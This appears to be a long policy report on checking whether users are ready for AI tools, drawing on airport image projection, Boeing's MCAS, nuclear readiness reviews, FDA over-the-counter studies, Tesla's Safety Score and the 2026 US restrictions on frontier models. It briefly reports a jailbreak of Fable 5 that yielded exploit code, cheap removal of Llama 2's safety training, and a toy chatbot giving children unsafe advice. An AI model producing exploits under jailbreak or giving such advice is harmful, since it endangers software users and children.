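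Airport screeners saw an average of 345 seeded images every six months. A triage nurse whose hospital planted errors in 2% of her drafts would see only 50 in a year. The airport's figures may not apply exactly to hospitals, but with so few errors per nurse, a hospital would probably learn much more about the whole department than about any one nurse.

Scores on seeded images also have to predict how well people detect real threats. The airport had sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners caught the items in 79% of these 1,184 covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the fake images, the odds of passing a covert test rose by almost half. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a score of 90% on the fakes doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of actual weapons.

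One reason may be that many of the fakes are unconvincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot these flaws could score well while getting worse at finding weapons. Similarly, if every planted allergy was to penicillin, a nurse could score well by checking only for that allergy while getting worse at catching others.

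The airport's system also recorded only whether screeners caught the fakes. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. A hospital should record its nurses' false-rejection rate as well.

### The risks of planting errors in patients' notes

Planting errors in triage notes is riskier than showing a fake bomb on a screen, because a false entry can hurt a patient. If the hospital planted errors in 2% of its 100,000 notes a year, nurses would see 2,000 altered notes. Even if they caught 90%, they would sign the other 200 with the errors still in them. The software would therefore have to stop every altered note when the nurse signed it, and show her the error and the original draft before any doctor could read the note. A fault in that software could put a wrong note into a patient's record.

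Reading the original drafts would take about 100 hours a year at three minutes each. Patients would wait during those minutes, and the nurse might mention a planted error to a doctor before signing. The hospital could exclude patients who need immediate treatment, but then it wouldn't learn how nurses check drafts in the most urgent cases.

Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. If planted errors keep nurses alert, nurses might catch fewer of the model's errors once the hospital stops seeding. A nurse who sees twice as many wrong drafts may also trust the model less than its accuracy warrants and reject good drafts.

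Buser and colleagues warn that feedback also carries a risk, because a screener who raises an alarm and learns that it wasn't caused by a fake may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. They recommend keeping covert tests for this reason, and because the fakes test only how people read X-rays, while covert tests can also cover hand searches. For triage, an actor could pose as a patient with a known history to check whether the nurse asks about allergies.

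Some screening systems show prerecorded images of whole bags between the real images, which avoids altering the real ones. They can also include harmless bags to measure false alarms. A triage nurse would notice if a patient on her screen wasn't in the room, so this method suits reviewers who work only from records, like the clinicians whose success rate Chatrath and colleagues had to assume. For the nurses, the hospital would probably do better to seed errors in recorded cases first and use live seeding sparingly.

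### Who decides how much training is enough?

An auditor can only check nurses against a standard, and whoever sets it may want it to be low. Boeing had an interest in a low standard when it developed the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. A faulty sensor caused MCAS to do this repeatedly in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

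Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training for pilots switching from the previous model, according to a congressional report quoted by the aviation news site AirInsight. The discount could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on that contract alone, according to CBS News.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how Boeing employees discussed the MCAS software in 2013. They worried that calling it a new function could lead to "greater certification and training impact", and planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. They checked the plan with a fellow Boeing employee whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised to do certification work on its behalf. He agreed, although he was supposed to protect the public's interests.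 In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

Boeing replied that its staff had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and described it as new. And MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. The committee answered that the FAA received the information in a form that hid its importance. A review by several aviation authorities also found that Boeing had given fragments of the information to disconnected groups, which made it difficult for anyone to see the whole.

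Better training might not have prevented the crashes, since MCAS had a design fault: it relied on a single sensor at a time. But pilots couldn't prepare for a system they had never heard of. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reported that, as of September 2020, regulators in the US, Canada and Europe were expected to require simulator training even for pilots who had flown older 737s.

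The developer of a triage tool could sell more copies by promising that nurses need no training, and an understaffed hospital would like to believe it. The developer still has to supply much of the information, because it knows the model's faults best. But neither the developer nor a hospital manager with a budget to protect should decide alone which faults nurses need to practise on.

A public regulator can also give in to pressure from the company it oversees. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the House committee found FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. An auditor therefore needs protection from such pressure as well as formal independence.

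### Reviews before a nuclear facility starts up

The US Department of Energy separates getting ready from checking readiness. Its nuclear facilities can't start or restart certain hazardous operations until a review team has examined them and the responsible officials have approved. The department's current order, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), requires the team to conclude in its final report whether the start-up can proceed safely.

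An earlier version, the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Start Up or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2010), says managers must get the facility ready themselves before reviewers verify it, rather than use the review to get ready. This discourages managers from presenting a half-prepared facility and relying on reviewers to tell them what still needs to be done. It also keeps reviewers from judging their own advice.

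The Department of Energy's archived guide *Procedure 7. Evaluating and Conducting Readiness Assessments (RAs)* forbids team members from reviewing work they are directly responsible for. The team leader must document the members' qualifications and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.

The reviews are only partly independent, because under the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), the department's own line managers wrote the procedures that defined the review process. The orders also don't show how many unsafe start-ups the reviews have prevented.

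The hospital could copy the basic design at modest cost. Its own trainers would prepare the nurses, and the hospital would declare them ready. A team of nurses and software specialists from another hospital would then run the practical test with cases the trainers had never seen. They would also visit the night shift and ask whoever was on duty to show them how to turn the tool off.

### Do audits of AI companies reach the ward?

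Outside auditing of AI is still immature, and it focuses on developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) found that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Companies that gave outsiders deeper access usually did so under private contracts and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

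One proposal is for audits in which independent experts use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security. The auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including its decision-making and the models it uses internally.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels and could rule out significant deception at the highest. The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for developers of the most capable models in general. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible.

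A hospital could not learn from any of this whether its nurses catch wrong drafts. Auditors of the developer might confirm that the model invents allergies as rarely as the company claims, and that the company tells customers about the problem, but they would have no reason to visit the ward. Even the audits that governments are advised to require when they buy AI for health care would examine the company that sells the model.

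The two kinds of audit could still support each other. Suppose a developer's auditor accepts a 2% error rate because the developer says a nurse reviews every draft. Only the hospital can verify that claim, so the developer's report should state it as an assumption, and the hospital's auditor should test it and send the result back.

Some of the proposed protections would also suit audits of deployers. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient reviewer. A separate body would check the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. These rules matter for a hospital too, since it would normally choose and pay the auditor who decides whether it may use new software.

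### Which changes should void a result?

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers adjust their models and people change how they use them. They want every finding to come with a list of the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

The hospital's criterion is the strictest because it voids the nurses' results whenever the model, its instructions or the screen changes. At 100 hours per round of testing, a model that changed every month would take up 1,200 hours of nurses' time a year. A hospital would then be tempted to avoid retesting by not classifying updates as changes.

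Nuclear sites have a more practical rule. A manual published by EFCOG, a group of contractors that run Department of Energy sites, bases the depth of a new review on how much risk a change adds and how complex it is. Applied to the triage tool, this might work as follows:

| Change | Effect on the earlier result |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Void until nurses pass a test with the new model's drafts |
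| New instructions, or new information for the model to draw on | Void if a comparison finds different errors, otherwise a short retest |
| Allergy field or vital signs moved on the screen | Short practical retest |
| Tool extended to children | Still valid for adults, new test for children's cases |
| New nurses | Individual test for each, and a new department test if many have changed |
| Security fix that doesn't affect drafts or screens | Still valid once someone has confirmed this |

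To compare the old and new versions, the hospital would run both on the same recorded cases and have experts look for dangerous errors that only the new version made. If the experts found none in 1,000 independent cases, they could be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. They should compare the kinds of error as well as the totals.

The hospital or its auditor should run this comparison rather than rely on the developer's description of an update as minor. Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to speed trim was technically defensible but left pilots unprepared.

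Expiry causes problems for people who depend on the system. When the new fentanyl rules took effect in March 2021, already certified doctors had to qualify again, and the FDA's *Changes to the TIRF REMS Implemented on March 29, 2021* acknowledged concerns about how the change was working. The hospital can reduce this problem by negotiating for the developer to keep the old version running while nurses qualify on the new one. Without this overlap, nurses would have to write every triage note themselves until they passed, so the hospital also needs to make sure they still can.

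## What can be done when the users are not known in advance?

The hospital can test its 40 triage nurses because it knows who they are and what they will do with the model, but the developer usually knows neither. It may offer the same model to hospitals, tax advisers, teenagers and people who type in their symptoms at home, and most of these users will never fill in a form about their skills.

A developer can pass the duty to deployers by contract, test samples of the public, unlock features for people who behave well, give everyone a short test, or sort users by a rough proxy such as age. Companies and regulators have tried all five, though mostly on products with a single purpose.

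### Why the hospital's method doesn't scale up

The hospital's criterion specifies one task. The developer of a general-purpose model can't specify a single task, because people use it for many, and a mistake that is harmless in a poem may be fatal in a dosage. The developer also has no complete list of errors to plant in a test, and a good catch rate on legal letters is weak evidence that users will catch errors in medical advice.

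Other companies also build products on the model. A developer might test people on its own chatbot, but the results may not hold when another firm puts the same model into an app for new parents, with different instructions and a different screen. OpenAI limits this problem in Daybreak by barring most customers from using the models on behalf of anyone else, but a developer that did the same with a general-purpose model would lose much of its market. Uses also change without a new product. A family might start using a chatbot to write letters and later ask it about a child's fever.

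If people can download the weights, the developer can't respond to any of these changes, because it can't monitor their copies, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. As Toh and Jain point out, anyone with a copy can retrain it, merge it with another model or connect it to outside tools, then upload the result for others to change again.

Tests of the original model may not apply to these later versions. Besides the Llama 2 experiment, in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training, Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which even retraining on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A developer could therefore show that ordinary people use its model safely and still not know whether they would use a modified copy safely.

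A deployer can still have its own readiness gate when a model's weights are open. For example, a hospital that downloads the model can test its nurses on its own copy, which nobody can update remotely.

### The unknown mix of users

Suppose a developer tests experts and novices on one kind of output. It finds that 2% of experts and 20% of novices misuse it, meaning here that they act on it in a way that harms them or someone else. If s is the share of users who are experts, the overall rate is:

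misuse rate = 2% × s + 20% × (1 − s)

If 90% of users are experts, the rate is 3.8%. If only 30% are experts, it is 14.6%. Testing more people would make the estimates of 2% for experts and 20% for novices more precise, but it wouldn't show what share of users will be experts. A developer willing to accept a rate of 5% would need that share to be at least 83%, which it can't confirm before release. The share could also fall later. A free version or a contract with schools might bring in millions of novices, even if the model and everyone's skill stayed the same.

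Counting people can also mislead, because some use the model more than others. If 90% of users are experts but each novice makes five times as many requests as each expert, novices make about 36% of all requests. The share of outputs that someone misuses is then 8.4%, more than twice the rate the developer would get by counting people.

One solution is to require the worst group to meet the limit. If novices are the worst group and fewer than 5% of them misuse the output, no mix of these novices and experts can exceed 5%. But the developer has to know which group is the worst. Children or people in a mental health crisis might do far worse than the novices in the test. A limit based on the worst group could also deny the model to experts who would have used it well.

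Even a rare problem can affect many people when a system has enough users. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. A problem that affects one in a million of them would affect 1,200 people, but a tester would need about three million participants for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

### Passing the duty on by contract

A developer that can't meet the users can make the businesses that serve them responsible for safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, sets extra conditions for products that give consumers advice in high-risk fields such as health care, law and finance. A qualified professional has to review the advice before the consumer gets it, and the business has to disclose that it uses AI. The review requirement is a kind of competence requirement, but it specifies a qualification, not how many errors the professional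 must catch. Anthropic also can't tell from the requests it receives whether a doctor read an answer before a patient did.

An AI developer may depend on outsiders to discover that a business has broken the contract. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the company FoloToy had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual practices with them. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy temporarily took the toy off sale. The contract allowed OpenAI to act quickly once the problem was public, but the bear was already on sale by then.

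Contracts can require verification in advance. Card networks such as Visa require shops to meet a common security standard. Shops with more than six million transactions a year generally have to supply an annual report by a qualified assessor, while most smaller shops assess themselves. A developer could similarly require an auditor's report from anyone who wants to use its model in toys or medical products, and let other businesses attest to their own compliance.

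Such a report does not guarantee that a business is secure. The US retailer Target said that it had been certified under the card standard in September 2013, weeks before thieves began stealing the details of about 40 million cards from its systems. Still, an assessor has at least looked at the business, whereas a developer that relies on a signature has not.

Contracts are hardest to enforce when the customer has the model's weights. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one of the models for military purposes. Meta said this use was unauthorised, but it could not cut off the researchers' access because they had their own copy of the weights.

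### Testing samples of the public

The FDA faces a similar problem with drugs sold over the counter. It can't test every buyer, so it asks companies to study samples of people before it approves nonprescription sale. One example is Opill, a contraceptive pill made by HRA Pharma. Women have to take it at about the same time each day, and those who have ever had breast cancer must not take it. FDA (2023) described the evidence in a briefing for its outside advisers.

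| Study | What participants did | Result for Opill, as FDA's reviewers counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Label comprehension | Answered questions about the label while they had it in front of them | Comprehension fell short of the 90% target for 7 of 14 key messages |
| Self-selection | Read the label and decided whether the pill was suitable for them | Only 25 of the 92 people who shouldn't have used it on their own ruled themselves out |
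| Actual use | Took the pill home and recorded each dose in an electronic diary for up to 24 weeks | About a third reported improbable doses, such as more tablets than they had received |

Each study tests something the previous one can't. A woman may understand that the pill is unsuitable for people with a certain condition but not realise that she has it. Or she may correctly judge that it is suitable for her and then forget to take it. According to FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), comprehension results do not predict how people will behave. Written AI-literacy tests have the same limitation.

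Opill's self-selection study is a real example of the mixture problem. FDA's reviewers found that 85.1% of the 1,772 participants made the right decision, close to the usual target. But the pill was acceptable for 1,680 of them, and 88% of these correctly said so. Of the 92 for whom it wasn't, only 27% ruled themselves out. If unsuitable people had made up 30% of the sample instead of 5%, and each group had answered as before, the overall figure would have been about 70%. FDA therefore treats the share of unsuitable people who rule themselves out as the most important result.

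Even this share differs between sources. HRA Pharma put it at 85% (66 of 78 people), while *Evaluation of consumer self-selection of a proposed over-the-counter, progestin-only daily oral contraceptive* put it at 65% (66 of 102).

HRA Pharma and FDA disagreed about who was medically unsuitable for the pill, and about how to count people who wrongly said it was fine for them but then didn't buy it. HRA Pharma counted these cases as correct decisions, while FDA pointed out that people decline to buy things for reasons unrelated to their health. A developer that tested the public on its own chatbot could similarly choose definitions that make its results look better, so it should agree on them with an independent assessor before seeing any results.

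A general sample also contains few people from the group at greatest risk. HRA Pharma therefore recruited 206 women with a history of breast cancer for a separate study, without telling them why they were chosen. By the FDA's count, 195 (95%) ruled themselves out, which met the target. Such a study estimates the failure rate in a high-risk group even when no one knows what share of buyers will belong to it.

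FDA still had doubts about the result. The women were answering a hypothetical question, since none could take the pill home, and only 5% had limited literacy. FDA wants about a third of participants in these studies to have limited literacy, to reflect the US population. It also acknowledges that companies use convenience samples of people who are easy to recruit, so the mix of participants in a study poorly predicts the mix of customers in a pharmacy.

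*FDA advisers unanimously support approval of over-the-counter birth control pill* (Healio, 2023) reports that FDA's advisers nevertheless backed the pill unanimously, and FDA approved it that July. FDA describes its thresholds as targets that inform a wider judgment of benefit and risk. Condoms and other contraceptives already sold without a prescription fail more than 10% of users in the first year, and almost half of US pregnancies are unintended. Healio also reports the argument that the people of greatest concern already see doctors often.

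A strict pass mark would have kept a potentially more effective contraceptive prescription-only. FDA's decision seems reasonable, but it was possible only because the agency could compare one drug with known alternatives for one purpose. The alternative to a chatbot might be a doctor, a search engine or no advice at all, depending on the user and the question.

### An extra step before the sale

Some drugs have risks that a label can't explain well enough. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), a rule finalised in December, lets companies sell such drugs without a prescription if buyers first meet an "additional condition", such as completing a questionnaire. The condition checks the readiness of buyers the company doesn't know, and the company is responsible for keeping it working. The company must run the condition exactly as FDA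 approved it and report any failures.

FDA postponed the rule's start from January to May 2025, and its *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product* reported in November 2026 that no drug had been approved under it. CHPA (2024), the trade association for makers of nonprescription drugs, supported the idea but objected that other companies could keep selling the same drug on prescription, which it said would reduce the incentive to use the new route.

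A trial of a cholesterol drug gives some idea of how such a step could work. In the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024), 1,196 people used a web application to find out whether they qualified for a statin. They entered their cholesterol, blood pressure and other medicines, and the application displayed one of three results: they could use the drug, should ask a doctor, or should not use it. More than 90% of the results matched a clinician's assessment.

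This is far better than the self-selection result for Opill, probably in part because the software applied the medical rules and participants only had to supply facts. The comparison is inexact because the drugs and measures differed. Only 4.1% of the statin participants had limited literacy, so the result may not hold for people who would struggle with the form.

The method also relies on honest answers from the person who will take the drug. The FDA tells people not to take one of these drugs without completing the step themselves, even if a relative bought it, but a website questionnaire can't stop them. Similarly, a parent who passes a chatbot's questionnaire could hand the phone to a child.

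### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla tried to judge drivers by their conduct. In September 2021 it let owners who had paid for its Full Self-Driving software request early access to a version for city streets. The car steered, braked and turned by itself, but the driver had to watch the road and take over when the software made a mistake.

Tesla first gave each applicant a Safety Score from 0 to 100, based on collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning and following other cars too closely. The score also fell if Autopilot, Tesla's existing driver-assistance system, had switched off because the driver kept ignoring warnings to pay attention. The first ordinary customers to get access, in October 2021, had perfect scores over at least 100 miles. Tesla then lowered the required score in steps, and in November 2022 it dropped the requirement for North American customers who had bought the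 software. By early 2023, about 400,000 people in the US and Canada had access.

Most of the score measured how well people drove by hand. Someone who brakes gently isn't necessarily good at watching software that drives well for an hour and then turns towards a cyclist. Only the Autopilot factor concerned supervision, and it recorded whether drivers ignored warnings, not whether they noticed the software's mistakes.

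The score also gave drivers a reason to behave strangely. Some owners said online that they had driven through yellow lights to avoid a penalty for hard braking, or made extra trips on quiet roads to raise their average. An applicant could drive carefully for a week, gain access, and then return to old habits.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later found problems that a driver score couldn't have fixed. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could break traffic laws or behave unpredictably at junctions, for example by going straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla fixed the fault with a software update.

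NHTSA also investigated Tesla's Autopilot and concluded in April 2024 that its checks on drivers' attention were too weak for how much the system let drivers do. The agency reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. Autopilot had never required a Safety Score, so the finding isn't evidence that the score failed, but it does show why monitoring has to continue after people gain access.

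These findings can't show how many crashes the score prevented. Tesla admitted its best-scoring drivers first and repeatedly changed the software while lowering the score threshold, so a comparison of early and late users couldn't separate the effect of the drivers from the effect of the software.

### A short test for everyone

Since June 2021, people who fly drones for fun in the US have had to pass The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST) and carry proof that they did. The free online test takes about half an hour, and the certificate never expires. A flyer who chooses a wrong answer gets an explanation and can change the answer, so everyone who finishes gets a perfect score.

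TRUST therefore shows that someone has seen the rules, but not that they can fly. The US requires much more of commercial drone pilots, who must score 70% on a 60-question exam at a test centre and complete further training every two years. The easy test is sensible for a hobby with a few basic rules, such as keeping the drone in sight and getting permission to fly near airports. But an ordinary drone takes off whether or not its owner has a certificate, so TRUST depends on people obeying the law.

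The number of drone accidents wouldn't show whether TRUST works. Since 2021, drones have changed, and US regulators have begun requiring many of them to broadcast their identity and location, which could also affect how people fly.

A universal test for chatbot users would have to cover much more. Annapureddy, Fornaroli and Gatica-Perez (2024), in *Generative AI Literacy*, propose twelve competencies, ranging from a basic understanding of AI to writing prompts, programming, and knowing the relevant law and ethics. They compiled the list from existing literature and did not test whether people with these competencies make fewer mistakes. They also describe AI literacy as a long-term, continuous process, which doesn't fit well with a certificate that never expires.

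A developer could choose a few points that matter to everyone, for example that the model can invent sources and that a confident tone isn't evidence. But the Estonian pupils who read a similar text about ChatGPT then rejected more of its good advice. Giving 1.2 billion people a 20-minute test would take 400 million hours, and they could have a chatbot answer the questions.

### Age as a proxy

Chatbot companies already sort unknown users by age. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether each account on ChatGPT's consumer plans belonged to someone under 18 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Accounts that seem to belong to teenagers get extra protection from sensitive or potentially harmful content.

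According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an updated prediction may later move an adult's account to the teen version, and the owner then has to verify their age to leave it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) reported that this was happening. Affected users could correct the mistake through Persona, the company that also checks Daybreak applicants, but some had to submit an official ID or a selfie video. The complaints show that the system makes mistakes but not how often, and OpenAI gave no error rate when it announced the system.

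The system's accuracy depends on the share of minors it misses and the share of adults it wrongly flags. Even if OpenAI published both rates, the number of errors would still depend on the mix of minors and adults among its users. Suppose, for illustration, that the system misses 10% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults among 1.2 billion users.

| Share of users under 18 | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Share of flagged accounts that belong to adults |
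|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 million | 54 million | 33% |
| 2% | 2.4 million | 59 million | 73% |

With the same error rates, the system could be mostly right or mostly wrong about the accounts it flags. If it were adjusted to flag fewer adults, fewer would have to show identification, but it would normally also miss more minors.

Age is a reasonable basis for a rule meant to protect children, but it is a poor measure of competence. A 16-year-old programmer may check a chatbot's code better than her parents could, and a 50-year-old may believe everything a chatbot tells him about his heart. An adult's age is also no guide to their intentions.

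### What works without a fixed task?

Contracts and age checks are the easiest to apply to open-ended use, because neither requires the developer to know what people will ask. A contract can ban whole categories of use, and an age check can apply to every conversation. But an age check doesn't measure skill, and a contract does so only if it specifies a test, which has to be based on a particular task.

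| Response | For open-ended use of a model | For a fixed task |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the deployer | Can ban uses and allow the developer to cut off hosted access | Can also require a particular test and an auditor's report |
| Samples of the public | Can cover only the dangerous uses that testers choose | Can estimate the failure rate in each important group |
| Observed conduct | Can reveal repeated attempts at abuse | Can show whether a user catches known errors |
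| Short universal test | Can teach a few general warnings | Can cover the basic rules of one activity |
| Age check | Works for any request, with the same errors | Adds little unless age matters to the task |

Studies of the public are still worth doing for a general-purpose model if the developer starts with the worst likely outcomes. For example, the developer could recruit people who take blood thinners and see whether they follow plausible but dangerous advice about painkillers. As in HRA Pharma's study of women with a history of breast cancer, participants shouldn't know why they were chosen. They also shouldn't take any medicine on the basis of the test. A good result would reduce concern about that use but not about the thousands of untested ones.

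Observed conduct could work better for AI agents than it did for Tesla, because a developer can test the relevant skill directly. Before letting a coding agent run commands without approval, the developer could have the agent propose a few harmful commands in a safe copy of the user's project and count how many the user stops. But someone who catches a command that deletes files might not notice a bad clause in a contract, so passing should unlock the agent only for the kind of work tested.

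This suggests separating the riskiest features from the rest of a general-purpose product. A chatbot could discuss diabetes with anyone but require a questionnaire, like FDA's extra step, before opening an insulin dose calculator. The developer could then test the calculator on samples of patients and measure how many unsuitable people got through. The questionnaire would work best when the tool can do something the ordinary chatbot can't, such as send a dose to an insulin pump. If the tool only does arithmetic, a patient who fails the questionnaire can ask the chatbot for the same calculation without mentioning insulin.

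## Whom does a gate keep out, and how long does it hold?

Larger gates can fail the same way as the insulin questionnaire, because people with bad intentions may find another route while legitimate users wait. In June 2026 the US government restricted the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The known conditions for access were nationality and official approval, not user readiness.

### The June restrictions

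On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of cyber defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either version to any foreign national, even one who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

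The government cited national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, that is, get around their safeguards with unusual prompts. Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable 5 and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given no specific details of their concern in the letter.

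Anthropic tested the same tasks on older and weaker models. Several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that the problem was more serious and that the bypass let people find previously unknown flaws and write working attacks. Officials haven't published evidence that would settle the question.

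On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The same day, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, a series whose strongest model is Sol. At the government's request, only about 20 customers got access, and officials approved them one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

US officials say that early access lets them look for threats, such as cyberattacks and military misuse, before a model spreads. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but warned in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. According to TechCentral, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers". OpenAI also picks the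 customers for Daybreak, although applicants there can at least read the main conditions.

The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day, 19 days after losing it. OpenAI released Sol more widely in July, after the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated it.

If Anthropic had been able to apply the June directive as written, an American who knew nothing about computer security could have kept using Fable 5, while the head of security at a British hospital would have lost it. Officials may have privately considered the skills of the companies they approved for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, but neither they nor the developers published any skill requirement. Fable 5 returned after Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops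 the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Access by then apparently depended on the model's safeguards rather than its users' readiness, since nobody had asked users to learn anything.

### What replaced them?

The June order called for a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. In early August, a White House official said the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House wouldn't say what it contained or who had seen it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that only participating companies would get the details.

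The White House framework was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, allied countries' own testers could lose their chance to examine a model before release.

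The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Just Security points out that the order itself creates no mandatory licence, and that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. But the directive against Anthropic used export control law, which is already binding. A developer that saw Fable 5 become unavailable within days of its launch has a strong reason to take part. The GPT-5.6 preview had also gone further than the order by producing what Quartz (2026) calls a "government-curated access list".

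In September the White House moved towards self-policing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary accord in which six companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies set deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its controls, and an independent board committee should aim to have met to review compliance.

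Like the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, these commitments concern models and the companies that build them, not the people who use them.

### Winning access and being allowed to use it

An applicant who passes a developer's gate may face another at work. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines this problem among academic researchers, who can apply for free or discounted AI models and computing power. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, calls the difference between winning access and having permission to use it the "authorization gap".

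She collected the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met her criteria. AI companies ran six of these, a public agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran three. An AI model coded each programme twice on ten points, such as who could apply and how long access lasted. Neither pass had access to the other's results.

| What the public terms contained | Programmes out of 10 |
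|---|---|
| At least one explicit condition for applicants | 9 |
| A strict limit on the type of institution | 5 |
| No stated length of access | 6 |
| No measure of use or results | 7 |
| No statement of who is responsible for use | 5 or 7, depending on the pass |
| No clear route from award to use without further action by the institution | 8 or 9, depending on the pass |

Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements for applicants' institutions, but both passes found only three in total. Programmes mostly explained who could get in and were much vaguer about what happened next.

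The last row of the table is the weakest evidence. It includes unclear cases as well as confirmed obstacles, and the two passes often classified individual programmes differently. Two passes by an AI model are also less independent than two human coders, since the model could make the same mistake in both.

Lavinda also followed her own case, after she won a 25-seat workspace for a research team that included supervised students. Her university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools, so she asked for permission and promised to use only public or unrestricted information. The system issued an automatic ticket. Eighteen days later, she had not received a decision, a request for documents or the name of anyone responsible. Several of these awards last a year, and 18 days is about 5% of that.

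One case can't show how common such delays are, and the university may have been reviewing the request without telling her. But a programme that measures success by awards would count hers, even though her team hadn't received permission to start. Lavinda wants programmes to report what share of recipients ever use their access and how long they take to begin. Developers could publish the same figures for defenders, since a hospital that has approval for Daybreak but is waiting for its own legal department gets no protection from the model.

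### Defenders in allied countries

Woodward and Rogoyski, at the University of Surrey, argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence. In June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost that access without warning or published criteria, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

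The government first relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 for US organisations, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners. A flaw in widely used software is equally dangerous in Europe and the US. A defender in Paris who finds it first can help the software's users in Chicago, so excluding that defender can also harm Americans.

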